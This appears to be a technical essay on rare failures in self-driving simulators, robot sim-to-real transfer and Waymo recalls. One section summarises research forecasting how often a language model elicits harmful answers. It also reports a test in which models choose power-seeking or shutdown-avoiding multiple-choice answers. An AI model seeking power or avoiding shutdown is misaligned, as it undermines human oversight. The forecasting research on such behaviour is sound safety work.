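The simulated traffic and the crash re-runs both start from records of driving. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that draws on much more than such records. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos. Most driving simulators of this type learn only from recordings made by their developer's own cars, and those recordings include few floods and no elephants. Genie 3's training videos presumably include many of both. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a lion, and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

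Waymo's cars use lidar as well as cameras, so Waymo trained the model further to produce the three-dimensional lidar readings its own sensors would return, along with matching camera images. The internet has plenty of elephant videos but hardly any lidar recordings of elephants made with Waymo's equipment. The model therefore has to generate those readings from what it learned about other objects.

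Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- With driving actions, they can make the car take a different route from the one in a recording, for instance to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of giving way. Simulators that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down visually when the car strays too far, because no camera saw the street from there. The world model fills in the missing views.
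- With scene layouts, they can change the road, the traffic lights and what other road users do.
- With written instructions, they can change the weather or the time of day, or ask for an entirely new scene.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam or phone video into a simulation with Waymo's full set of sensors. Waymo considers this the most realistic use because the scene comes from actual footage. But the model must still generate anything the original camera didn't capture, such as what other drivers do next if the simulated car brakes where the filming car kept going.

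This makes it much easier to add a new kind of event to the list. An engineer who thinks of a tsunami may now only need to write a sentence or find a video. In a week, a team could list strange things that might happen on a road and make a rough simulation of each one. But a kind of event that nobody thinks to ask for will normally still be left out.

Waymo says the model prepares its cars for rare situations before they meet them on the road, but it reports no measured effect on road safety. To measure one, it would have to compare cars trained with and without the generated scenes, and it publishes no such comparison, even in simulation. Floods would be a good first case to test, since they were the subject of a driverless-car recall in 2026.

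Importance sampling can't estimate the real failure rate here either, because nobody knows how often cars meet lions or what share of those meetings resemble the generated scenes. If the car fails in 3 of 100 generated lion scenes, engineers can investigate those failures, but they can't conclude that the car would fail in 3% of meetings with lions on real roads.

### How Meteor searches for its own scenarios

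Mobileye's tool Meteor, announced in May 2026, reduces the need for an engineer to think of the rare event. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that rare failures have little effect on a normal training objective. Suppose a network fails to detect a fallen motorcyclist in 90 per cent of cases, and such scenes make up one in 10 million training examples. Fixing the fault would lower the average error by only 9 in 100 million.

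They propose to minimise the error on the worst scenario instead:

L(θ) = max over s in S of E[loss(θ, x)], with x drawn from G(s)

Here θ is the network's adjustable values, S is a set of named scenarios, G(s) produces many variations of scenario s, and E is the average over those variations. In the example, the fallen motorcyclist scenario now contributes an error of 0.9 however rarely it occurs, and training focuses on it until another scenario has a higher error.

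Averaging within each scenario protects the method from bad data. A search for the single worst example might focus on one mislabeled picture. Among 200 variations of a fallen motorcyclist, one wrong label changes the error rate by at most half a percentage point.

Meteor's job is to find the worst scenarios. It uses a model that can process both images and text, and it works through a searchable collection of millions of hours of driving video, in which each clip has a written description of about 120 words. The loop has four steps:

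1. Hypothesis. Meteor examines the network's mistakes and suggests a common cause. In one example, the network seems to need to see a head, torso and legs before it gives enough weight to a pedestrian.
2. Retrieval. It writes searches that should find more cases, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", and picks the most informative results.
3. Generation. If there are too few real examples, a generative model makes more. Mobileye calls its tool for this Genario, and says that it can vary the obstacle, the road layout, the light and the weather.
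4. Check. Meteor runs the network on the collected examples. If the error is clearly worse than average, it accepts the hypothesis and sends the examples to the training procedure.

The check is a good idea because it stops engineers from spending time on a one-off mistake. It would be more convincing with a second check after training, on variations that the network had not trained on. The pesticide paradox applies here too, since a network will do well on scenes it has trained on whether or not it has learned anything more general.

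Most of Mobileye's examples concern detection, where the right answer is usually clear, such as whether a picture contains a pedestrian. Driving decisions are harder to fit into this scheme because a generated scene might show a collision that no driver could avoid, and an objective that always prioritizes the worst scenario would keep selecting it. Neither of Mobileye's two announcements gives figures for how much Meteor reduced errors, so outsiders can't tell whether the loop works in practice.

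### Can anyone list the long tail?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that the long tail is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". Koopman, Kane and Black had argued against this kind of confidence seven years earlier, in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019). They accept that a developer with a simulator doesn't have to wait for a known rare event to happen in a road test. But the developer still has to find out which rare events matter, and even a perfect simulator doesn't identify them. They conclude that simulation doesn't reduce the number of road miles needed to observe rare events in the first place.

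Meteor partly answers this objection. It can find a kind of failure that no engineer has written down, as long as the recordings contain examples. For instance, a loose horse that nobody noticed in the data could become a named scenario. Some kinds of event that were unforeseen under the strict definition would then be listed before they cause harm.

Mobileye may also have far more road miles to search than a driverless-taxi company. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that people in ordinary cars can collect much of the data, and Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. If each drove 30 miles a day, they would cover 240 million miles daily, nearly as far as Waymo's driverless cars had gone in total by June 2026. Something that happens once in a billion miles would happen about every four days. Mobileye would learn about it only if the cars uploaded the relevant data,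 and they probably don't upload everything their sensors detect.

The rest of the objection still stands. Meteor starts from the network's mistakes on training data, so it can count the network's response to an event as a mistake only if the event is in that data and correctly labelled. Mobileye also says that Meteor isn't meant to find "black swan" events, which it describes as practically unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that the tool can name. With that definition, it isn't surprising that the tool can list every reproducible error, and the claim doesn't cover errors the tool can't describe.

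A good search tool can plausibly list most of the repeated failures in a very large collection of recordings, which is a more modest version of the claim. Mobileye could test this with the Good–Turing estimate by counting how many of Meteor's scenarios have appeared only once, but it has not published that count.

### Checking an event that nobody has recorded

A generated scene can be wrong in ways that a viewer wouldn't notice. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulator from Tsinghua University, Mercedes-Benz and other institutions, illustrates how developers currently measure realism. It adds eight kinds of dangerous situations, inspired by the European crash-test programme, to 47 recorded clips. An engineer writes a sentence such as "a white car is moving across the front-right area". One model creates the car, GPT-4o chooses its size and path, and another model cleans up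 the video. This process produced 300 closed-loop scenarios.

Li and colleagues judge the images with a standard measure, the Fréchet inception distance. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the measure compares the averages and spread of those numbers for generated and real images. The clean-up step improved the score by about 29 points, which is good evidence that the images look more like real ones overall. The score doesn't measure whether a real driver would follow the path GPT-4o chose. It also doesn't show whether a particular rare object looks right, because errors in a few unusual images hardly affect the averages.

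They also trained an existing driving network on the generated scenes and report a 5 per cent lower collision rate on NeuroNCAP, another simulated benchmark. Collision rate is better evidence than picture quality because it measures driving. But improvement in a second simulator shows only that the two simulators have something in common. Recordings or physical tests would be needed to show that real roads share it.

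A developer with no recordings of an event can test the method on events that have been recorded. It could remove every flood from a world model's training data, use the model to generate floods, and compare them with the removed recordings. The comparison should cover how vehicles slowed down, the lidar returns from the water, and above all whether the driving system failed equally often in the generated and recorded scenes. If the model did well on floods, fires and fallen trees that were all withheld from its training, there would be some reason to trust it on a tsunami. This is still an argument by analogy, and it may fail for the strangest events because they resemble the withheld ones least.

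Developers can also physically check parts of an event that they can't stage in full. For a tsunami, a team can drive a vehicle up to a shallow pool on a test track and record the vehicle's sensor readings of the moving water.

How much realism a scene needs depends on its purpose. To train a car to stop before deep water, a simulator has to make the water look roughly right, but errors in how furniture floats won't matter. To estimate how often the car would drive into deep water, it also has to produce shallow puddles and deep floods in realistic proportions, with the glare and spray that make them hard to tell apart. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulation can mislead developers by making a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. Failures in generated scenes are often still useful, because an engineer can look at one and judge whether it could really happen, while a success gives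 the engineer much less to examine.

### Forecasting rare failures in language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem with rare failures, but they can test the real product. A language model's input is text, so a tester can send it the same kind of message a user would, without simulating tyres or lidar. However, a safety test can miss rare failures because it may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand queries, while a popular model handles billions a day.

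Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures at that larger scale from small tests. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same query, so a query that gets a safe answer in a test might get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*, and they estimate it by asking repeatedly or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.

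A test in which every answer was safe can still contain information about risk, because some queries came closer to failure than others. Near misses provide similar information about driving risk.

The next step is to look at how the worst query's elicitation probability rises as the test grows. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^-8, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10^-4. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the probability will be 10^-2 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^-1 for the worst of 100,000. That last query would produce a harmful answer in one of every ten attempts, even though such an answer looked practically impossible in the 100-query test.

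Jones and colleagues predict this pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). If the theory's conditions hold, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

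### How well the forecasts held

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Another language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 per cent of cases. Across all the query-set sizes tested, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This advantage matters because a forecast that is too low would give the developer false confidence.

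A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A line fitted to ten data points is fairly imprecise, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

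The method did better on some other questions. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power or avoiding being switched off. The forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would need a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended use.

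Small risks can add up even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

### Why use has to resemble the test

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. The researchers ensured this by splitting one pool of generated queries into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, which let them study the effect of scale separately from the effect of new kinds of query. The mathematics also requires this assumption, because the highest test scores could not otherwise predict later extremes.

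Real users may break the assumption. Jones and colleagues note that attackers change their queries in response to what the model does, and that people find new uses for a model as it becomes more capable. Suppose a test contains only English questions, and a year later someone discovers that the model gives harmful answers to questions written as Welsh poems. The line fitted to the English questions would not have predicted this. Similarly, testing in a simulator can't reveal a crash that the simulator can't produce.

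A developer can reduce the problem by building its test from real past queries instead of generated ones, or by releasing the model to a small group first. Both methods capture only how people use the model now, so Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurement after release. The developer can then update the forecast as new kinds of query arrive and intervene if the worst elicitation probabilities start to rise.

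The experiments also checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, because checking them for billions of queries would have cost too much. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line over six powers of ten instead of three. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that range, but they haven't tested it.

Alternatively, developers can search for queries that make the model fail, much as simulated traffic can be trained to cause crashes. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong queries. A developer could use the search to find failures and the forecast to estimate how soon users would run into them.

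The forecasting method might also work for driving. A developer could run each simulated scenario many times with slightly different sensor noise, record how often it ends in a crash, and extrapolate from the scenarios with the highest crash rates to a much larger set of scenarios. The forecast would apply to more scenarios of the kind the simulator already produces.

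## Transfer experiments: from simulator to physical machine

Failure rates measured in a simulator are useful only if a physical machine would behave in much the same way. A mathematical proof guarantees this when the simulator is nearly right everywhere, but developers cannot check whether it is nearly right about rare events. Roboticists have therefore looked for training methods that work even when the simulator is wrong, and have tested them on physical robot hands, legged robots and drones.

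### Why a good simulator can still mislead

The guarantee is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002. It concerns the value of a policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total score a system can expect from following it, with later points counting for less. A point earned t steps ahead counts as g^t, where g is a discount factor slightly below 1. With g = 0.99, the value depends mostly on roughly the next 100 steps, which take ten seconds at ten decisions a second.

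Suppose that in every state, and after every action, the simulator assigns at most a fraction e of the probability to the wrong next state. If it also scores outcomes correctly, the lemma, in the form that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses, gives

|simulated value − real value| ≤ e × V × g/(1 − g)

where V is the largest possible value. With g = 0.99, the last factor is 99. If e is one in 1,000, the simulated value can be wrong by up to about 10 per cent of V. If e is one in 100, it can be wrong by 99 per cent, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

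In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) showed that this limit is too pessimistic. The usual proof counts a new divergence between simulated and real outcomes at every step, even if they have already diverged. Lobel and Parr's limits for the same two cases are 9 and 50 per cent of V, and these can't be lowered further because some cases reach them. Their example is a tiny world in which the system earns a point at every step for ever in one version, while in the other each step carries a small chance of landing in a state where it never earns another point. A driving simulator that leaves out a small chance per step of sliding into a ditch differs from reality in the same way.

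These limits hold only if e is at least as large as the error in the worst state. Developers usually can't check every state, so they measure the average error on recorded data. Suppose a simulator is exactly right in 99,999 of 100,000 equally common states and completely wrong in the remaining one. Its average error is one in 100,000. If no state had a larger error than that, the simulated value would be within 0.1 per cent of V. But the error in the remaining state is 1, so e must be 1, and the lemma then gives no guarantee about the simulated value.

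If that state is deep floodwater and the simulator treats it as wet road, a system trained in the simulator may learn that a flooded underpass is a good short cut. It will then often enter a state that the recorded drivers avoided, so the average error over their drives is a poor guide to the error over its own. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a version of the lemma that uses average error and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

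### Training in many wrong simulators

In *domain randomization*, a developer trains the system in thousands of versions of a simulator, each wrong in a different way, instead of trying to make one exactly right. Before each practice run, a program draws new values for properties such as friction, weight, lighting and sensor noise. The system can't rely on any particular value, so it has to learn behavior that works across the whole range.

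In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. A block might be striped in one image and green in the next, so the network had to find it by shape rather than colour. They suggested that, with enough variety in training, the real world may look to the network like "just another variation". In real camera images, the network located objects to within 1.5 centimetres, even when other objects partly hid them.

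*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces domain randomization to 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomizing every simulator feature that has no basis in reality and slightly randomizing those that do.

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) explained why domain randomization can succeed despite its simplicity. They treated the simulator as a set of possible worlds, one for each combination of values for unknown quantities such as friction, and the real world as one member of the set. They proved that, under conditions they describe as mild, training across the set can produce a policy that works well in the real world without real training data.

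Memory is important in their theory. If a vehicle's steering might be wired normally or in reverse, a policy that reacts only to the present position can't handle both cases, because the same position calls for opposite actions. A policy with memory can turn the wheel slightly, observe which way the vehicle goes and steer accordingly. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes sets of systems where a linear controller that uses recent history can stabilise every system in the set, but no fixed linear controller without memory can.

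An unforeseen event may fall outside the simulated conditions. Simulating every possible level of friction doesn't add floodwater that lifts a car off the road. But an event can still resemble a simulated one in its effects on the machine, even if nobody thought of its cause. For example, cooking oil spilled on a road reduces the tyres' grip, as a simulated patch of low friction does.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

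In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the network only had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube. The network had about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

Earlier projects had set the ranges for randomization by hand. Akkaya and colleagues automated this:

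1. Start with a single simulated setting based on measurements of the real hand.
2. Choose one property, such as friction, and set it to the edge of its current range. Draw the other properties at random from their ranges.
3. Measure how well the network does there. If it does well on average, widen the range, and if it does badly, narrow it.
4. Repeat this for all the properties while the network trains on settings from the current ranges.

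The properties included friction, gravity, object sizes, motor delays and sensor noise. The researchers also added disturbances generated by networks with random values to stand in for unmodelled physical effects.

They first compared training methods on an easier task, rotating a block to one target position after another. The table gives the average number of successes in a row, up to 50.

| Ranges used in training | In the simulator (500 trials) | On the real hand (10 trials) |
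|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two networks performed about equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges did five times as well on the real hand. Ten trials give only a rough average, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also retested a network from their previous project. It had averaged 18.8 successes on the original hardware, but averaged only 4.0 after they modified the hand and its surroundings. Its ranges, which an engineer had tuned to the original machine, didn't cover the slightly different one.

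Randomization mattered even more for vision. A network trained without it to estimate the cube's orientation was off by about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

In ten attempts at a fully scrambled cube, the best network solved it twice and got at least halfway in six. It used sensors inside the cube to track the positions of the faces. An attempt ended early if the hand dropped the cube or took too long over a move.

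OpenAI also disturbed the hand in ways its training had not included. The researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together, and prodded it with a plush giraffe. The hand could still make most of the turns, though less well than usual. These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often each disturbance would make the hand fail.

Most of these surprises probably fell within the range of randomized effects. A glove changes the grip and shape of the fingers, and a prod applies an unexpected force. The simulator had varied friction, shapes and forces, although it had not modeled gloves or prods specifically. Tying two fingers together is harder to classify this way, because the simulated hand always had five separate fingers. Akkaya and colleagues attribute much of the success to the network's memory, which let it adjust to an unfamiliar hand while handling the cube.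 This fits Chen and colleagues' later theory.

### Walking on ground that was never simulated

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, to walk without cameras or lidar, using only sensors in its joints and a motion sensor in its body (*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, 2020). The simulated ground consisted of rigid hills, steps and stairs because simulators of the time handled mud, snow and undergrowth poorly. The researchers varied the friction, pushed the simulated robot and added noise to its sensor readings.

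Training had two stages. First, a teacher network learned by trial and error with information only a simulator can provide, such as the exact shape and friction of the ground under each foot. A student network then learned to copy the teacher using only sensor readings the real robot would have. As in DAgger, the student controlled the simulated robot while the teacher supplied the correct action at each step. Throughout, a program chose terrain that the robot could cross in 50 to 90 per cent of attempts, so that practice was neither too easy nor too hard.

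The student had to infer ground conditions from its own movement over the last two seconds. In a simulated test with a steady sideways push, it drifted 35.5 per cent less than a version that could use only the last fiftieth of a second.

Lee and colleagues then took the real robots through mud, snow, rubble, undergrowth and running water. In a forest, an older hand-designed controller often failed on loose branches and mud, while the new one never failed. The new controller was also faster, moving at 0.45 metres a second on moss compared with 0.20 for the older one. Two robots used it in four one-hour missions without a failure in an underground robotics competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about one every 80 minutes after four hours without a failure, but the older controller would have been unlikely to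 complete the missions without failing.

Indoors, the researchers loaded the robot with 10 kilograms, nearly a quarter of its own weight. They had never simulated this load, but the robot could still climb steps up to 13.4 centimetres high. With the older controller, it couldn't climb any step under the same load.

The simulator did not include mud, but it reproduced most of mud's effects on a leg. A foot in mud slips, drags or touches down later than expected, and low friction, random pushes and uneven steps had produced similar sensor readings in training. The robot also learned, without being programmed to, to lift a trapped foot higher on the next stride, and this response is the same whether a step or a root has trapped the foot.

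A cliff is outside the range. Lee and colleagues write that the robot will walk off one if an operator commands it to. More practice with slipping feet would not help, because the joint sensors register nothing unusual until the robot is already falling.

With vision, the robot could detect hazards earlier, but vision also introduces errors. Depth sensors can register tall grass as solid ground, or soft snow as a firm surface. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal a map of the terrain and deliberately corrupted it during training. *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes how the network learns how much of this information to use. If the map doesn't match what the feet encounter, the robot can fall back on walking by feel. ANYmal completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended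 for human walkers. Its training had covered surprises such as grass that looks solid, because the network had practised with incorrect maps.

### Swift and its 50 seconds of real flight

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained the racing drone Swift in a simulator that they made more accurate for one drone on one track, rather than randomizing the drone's physics (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

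The researchers first trained the control network in simulation for 50 minutes, during which it made 100 million decisions. They then flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds in total, while an external camera system recorded its exact position. These recordings showed how the drone's real motion differed from the simulated motion and how far its own position estimate drifted. The researchers added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the network further.

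Swift raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and recorded the fastest race time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared methods in a simulator with more realistic physics or sensor noise. A network trained with domain randomization couldn't complete a lap once either changed, while Swift succeeded in every setting. They acknowledge that the comparison was unfair because only Swift had learned from real flight data. The other methods improved when given the same data on sensor noise, but only Swift completed the track reliably. For a drone flying at the limit of its abilities, training on an accurate model of that drone seems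 to help more than training on many randomly varied models.

Swift was this accurate only in a narrow range of conditions. Its vision system depends on the track looking as it did in training, so a change in lighting can make it fail. The researchers hadn't trained Swift to recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies. The control network also received no information about the opponent, which makes the four collisions with other drones less surprising. Flying the same track more accurately would not have prepared Swift for any of these conditions, because they were all outside its training.

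Swift's method is a good way to close the sim-to-real gap for conditions that engineers can reproduce. It can't do this for an unforeseen event, because it relies on 50 seconds of recordings from the real conditions, which engineers can't collect before the event happens.

### Predicting real robots with learned world models

Engineers programmed the physics in most of the simulators used in these experiments. Robotics teams now also use world models learned from data. Researchers have used V-JEPA 2 to plan a robot's movements, and Waymo uses a world model to generate rare traffic scenes. The most direct evidence of how well these models match reality comes from running the same policies in a world model and on a real robot.

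*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted Veo 2, a video-generation model, to simulate a two-armed robot. Each test starts with images of a table from the robot's four cameras. The policy chooses the robot's next movements, Veo generates what the cameras would show, and the policy responds to the new images. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

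The team tested eight versions of its policy both in Veo and on real robots. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. On familiar tasks, Veo ranked the versions accurately but underestimated the robots' success rates.

To test unfamiliar conditions, the team used an image generator to add one of four things to each starting scene: a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an object the policy had never handled. It then built matching scenes on real tables. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least, the cloth more, and the new objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This figure is imprecise because it is based on only four kinds of change.

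The predictions were less informative for new objects, where all the policies did so badly that they were hard to tell apart. The videos could still show why a policy failed. For example, when the team told the robot to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead. Veo also has trouble simulating the gripper's contact with small objects, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere. It therefore poorly simulates difficult grips on unfamiliar objects, which are a likely cause of real failures.

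The team also used Veo to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. This is useful evidence that a world model can reveal a failure that nobody scripted. However, the team deliberately generated scenes with hazards, and it reports examples rather than the share of predicted dangers that turned out to be real.

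Later studies report similar agreement, though they differ in what they tested. *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, using 20 real trials for each policy. Its model learned from a robot's own unsupervised play. A version trained on human play did worst and often generated blurry video, so adding more varied training data doesn't help if that data looks unlike what the policies do.

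*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 situations. But its world model received the full sequence of actions for each attempt in advance. The policy never had to react to the generated video, so the test was closer to open-loop. It shows that the model can predict the outcome of known actions, which is easier than predicting what a policy will do when something unexpected appears.

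A high correlation also doesn't mean the predicted rates are right. If a world model added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate, the correlation would still be perfect. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks easier than they were in reality, although it had only five real attempts per combination of task and policy. Veo instead underestimated success rates, which is a safer error for a developer deciding whether a robot is ready.

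*DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one source of such optimism. When a robot missed an object, earlier world models sometimes showed it completing the grasp anyway. On average, they would predict a success rate of about 9 per cent for a policy that never succeeded. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than real robots. These false successes would do more harm in training than in testing, because a policy trained in such a model would be rewarded for missed grasps and might learn to make more of them. The flooded underpass example involves the same problem.

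A simulator can predict a robot's success rate accurately but get the causes of its failures wrong. A real robot might drop one cup in ten because its fingers slip, while the simulated robot fails equally often because it can't find the cup. An engineer who relied on the simulator would then fix the wrong part. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore compares why policies fail in a world model and in a reference environment, and the conditions in which they start to fail. For rare events, developers often most need to know those conditions, such as the depth of water at which a car should stop.

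### When variation can replace foresight

Varying the simulated conditions worked for the hand and the walking robots because different causes had similar effects. Mud, wet leaves and a loose board all change a foot's grip or push the leg off course. The engineers varied grip and pushes widely, which prepared the walking robots for all three without anyone having to anticipate them. Rare events that share effects are like the families in the earlier version of Koopman's example, where one fix works for a thousand kinds of surprise.

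The robots also had time to react and a suitable response. ANYmal can detect a slipping foot and correct it on the next step, and the right response to almost every surprise was to keep its balance and keep walking. A car that meets spilled diesel or a sudden crosswind is in a similar position. Simulated practice with a wide range of grip and sideways forces would probably help it, even if the simulation never included a diesel spill.

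Training in simulation on random variations of an ordinary road wouldn't prepare a self-driving car for a tsunami. The right response is to turn round and drive away before the wave arrives, and the training would never reward the car for doing that.

Wider ranges also make learning harder. In OpenAI's experiments, networks that trained from the start on a wide fixed range took much longer to learn than those whose range grew gradually. A policy that can't identify its current conditions may also have to act as if all of them were possible, and a car that treated every road as icy would be of little use. Memory helps, because a car that has had good grip for the last minute can drive normally until something changes.

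Developers therefore still need foresight, but they can apply it to effects instead of events. They can list the ways anything might alter a car's grip, its sensor readings or the movements of other road users, and then vary each one widely. This list is much shorter than a list of events, though it can also have gaps, such as the cliff in ANYmal's case. When a car fails on the road, engineers can check whether the effects it experienced were within the ranges it had practised. If so, the car needs better training on those effects; otherwise, engineers need to add to the simulator.

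## Incident reports from driverless cars, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's engineers can make this check because they have recordings of what a car's sensors detected and what its software decided. Outsiders rely mostly on what Waymo tells regulators. When a manufacturer in the United States decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must file a recall report with NHTSA that describes the defect, how it was discovered and the remedy. Waymo owns all its cars, so it usually carries out a recall by sending them new software or restricting where they drive, rather than taking them to a garage.

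Five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 involved situations that are rare for any one car:

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars could do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drive past a stopped school bus |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down for deep floodwater without stopping |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enter freeway construction zones at speed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving |
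| November 2026 | 4,488 | Move off before a police officer allowed it |

The first three counts come from Waymo's filings. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for each of the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 instead, but that is the number in the June filing and was probably carried over from it. None of these numbers measures how many cars malfunctioned. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a fault in one can lead to a recall of nearly the whole fleet.

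### School buses

When a school bus in Texas flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the manufacturer fills in. The fault involved an older software feature that keeps the car from blocking "priority vehicles", including public and school buses, and another part of the software that predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo changed the prediction method in a release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September.

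With the new predictions, the software in a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car out of the way, so it drove on while the stop arm was still out. According to Waymo, that feature had never caused this behaviour before the August release.

Waymo had clearly anticipated school buses, since it had written a feature for them. Its cars handled them worse after an update to a part of the software that wasn't specific to buses. Waymo described the behaviour as new in its filing. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if it was new, it would undermine safety claims based on mileage, because the earlier miles were driven with different software.

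A developer can look for this kind of fault by running every new release through a set of simulated school-bus scenes, but each scene has to include the wait after the car stops. The fault appeared during that wait, so the August software could have passed a test that ended once the car had stopped for the bus. Waymo's filing doesn't describe the tests the company ran before the release.

### The school-bus fix and the violations after it

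Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then kept going. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a car in Atlanta that had pulled out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and every affected car had it by 17 November. The corrected software no longer gives clearing the way priority over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

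Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*), so it probably catches violations that other cities miss. On 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road. Some of these cars may not yet have received the correction, since Waymo took until 17 November to install it on all its cars. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused.

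In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a car park for testing. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, told School Transportation News that there were two or three more violations after the test. The total number of violations had reached 24 by mid-January.

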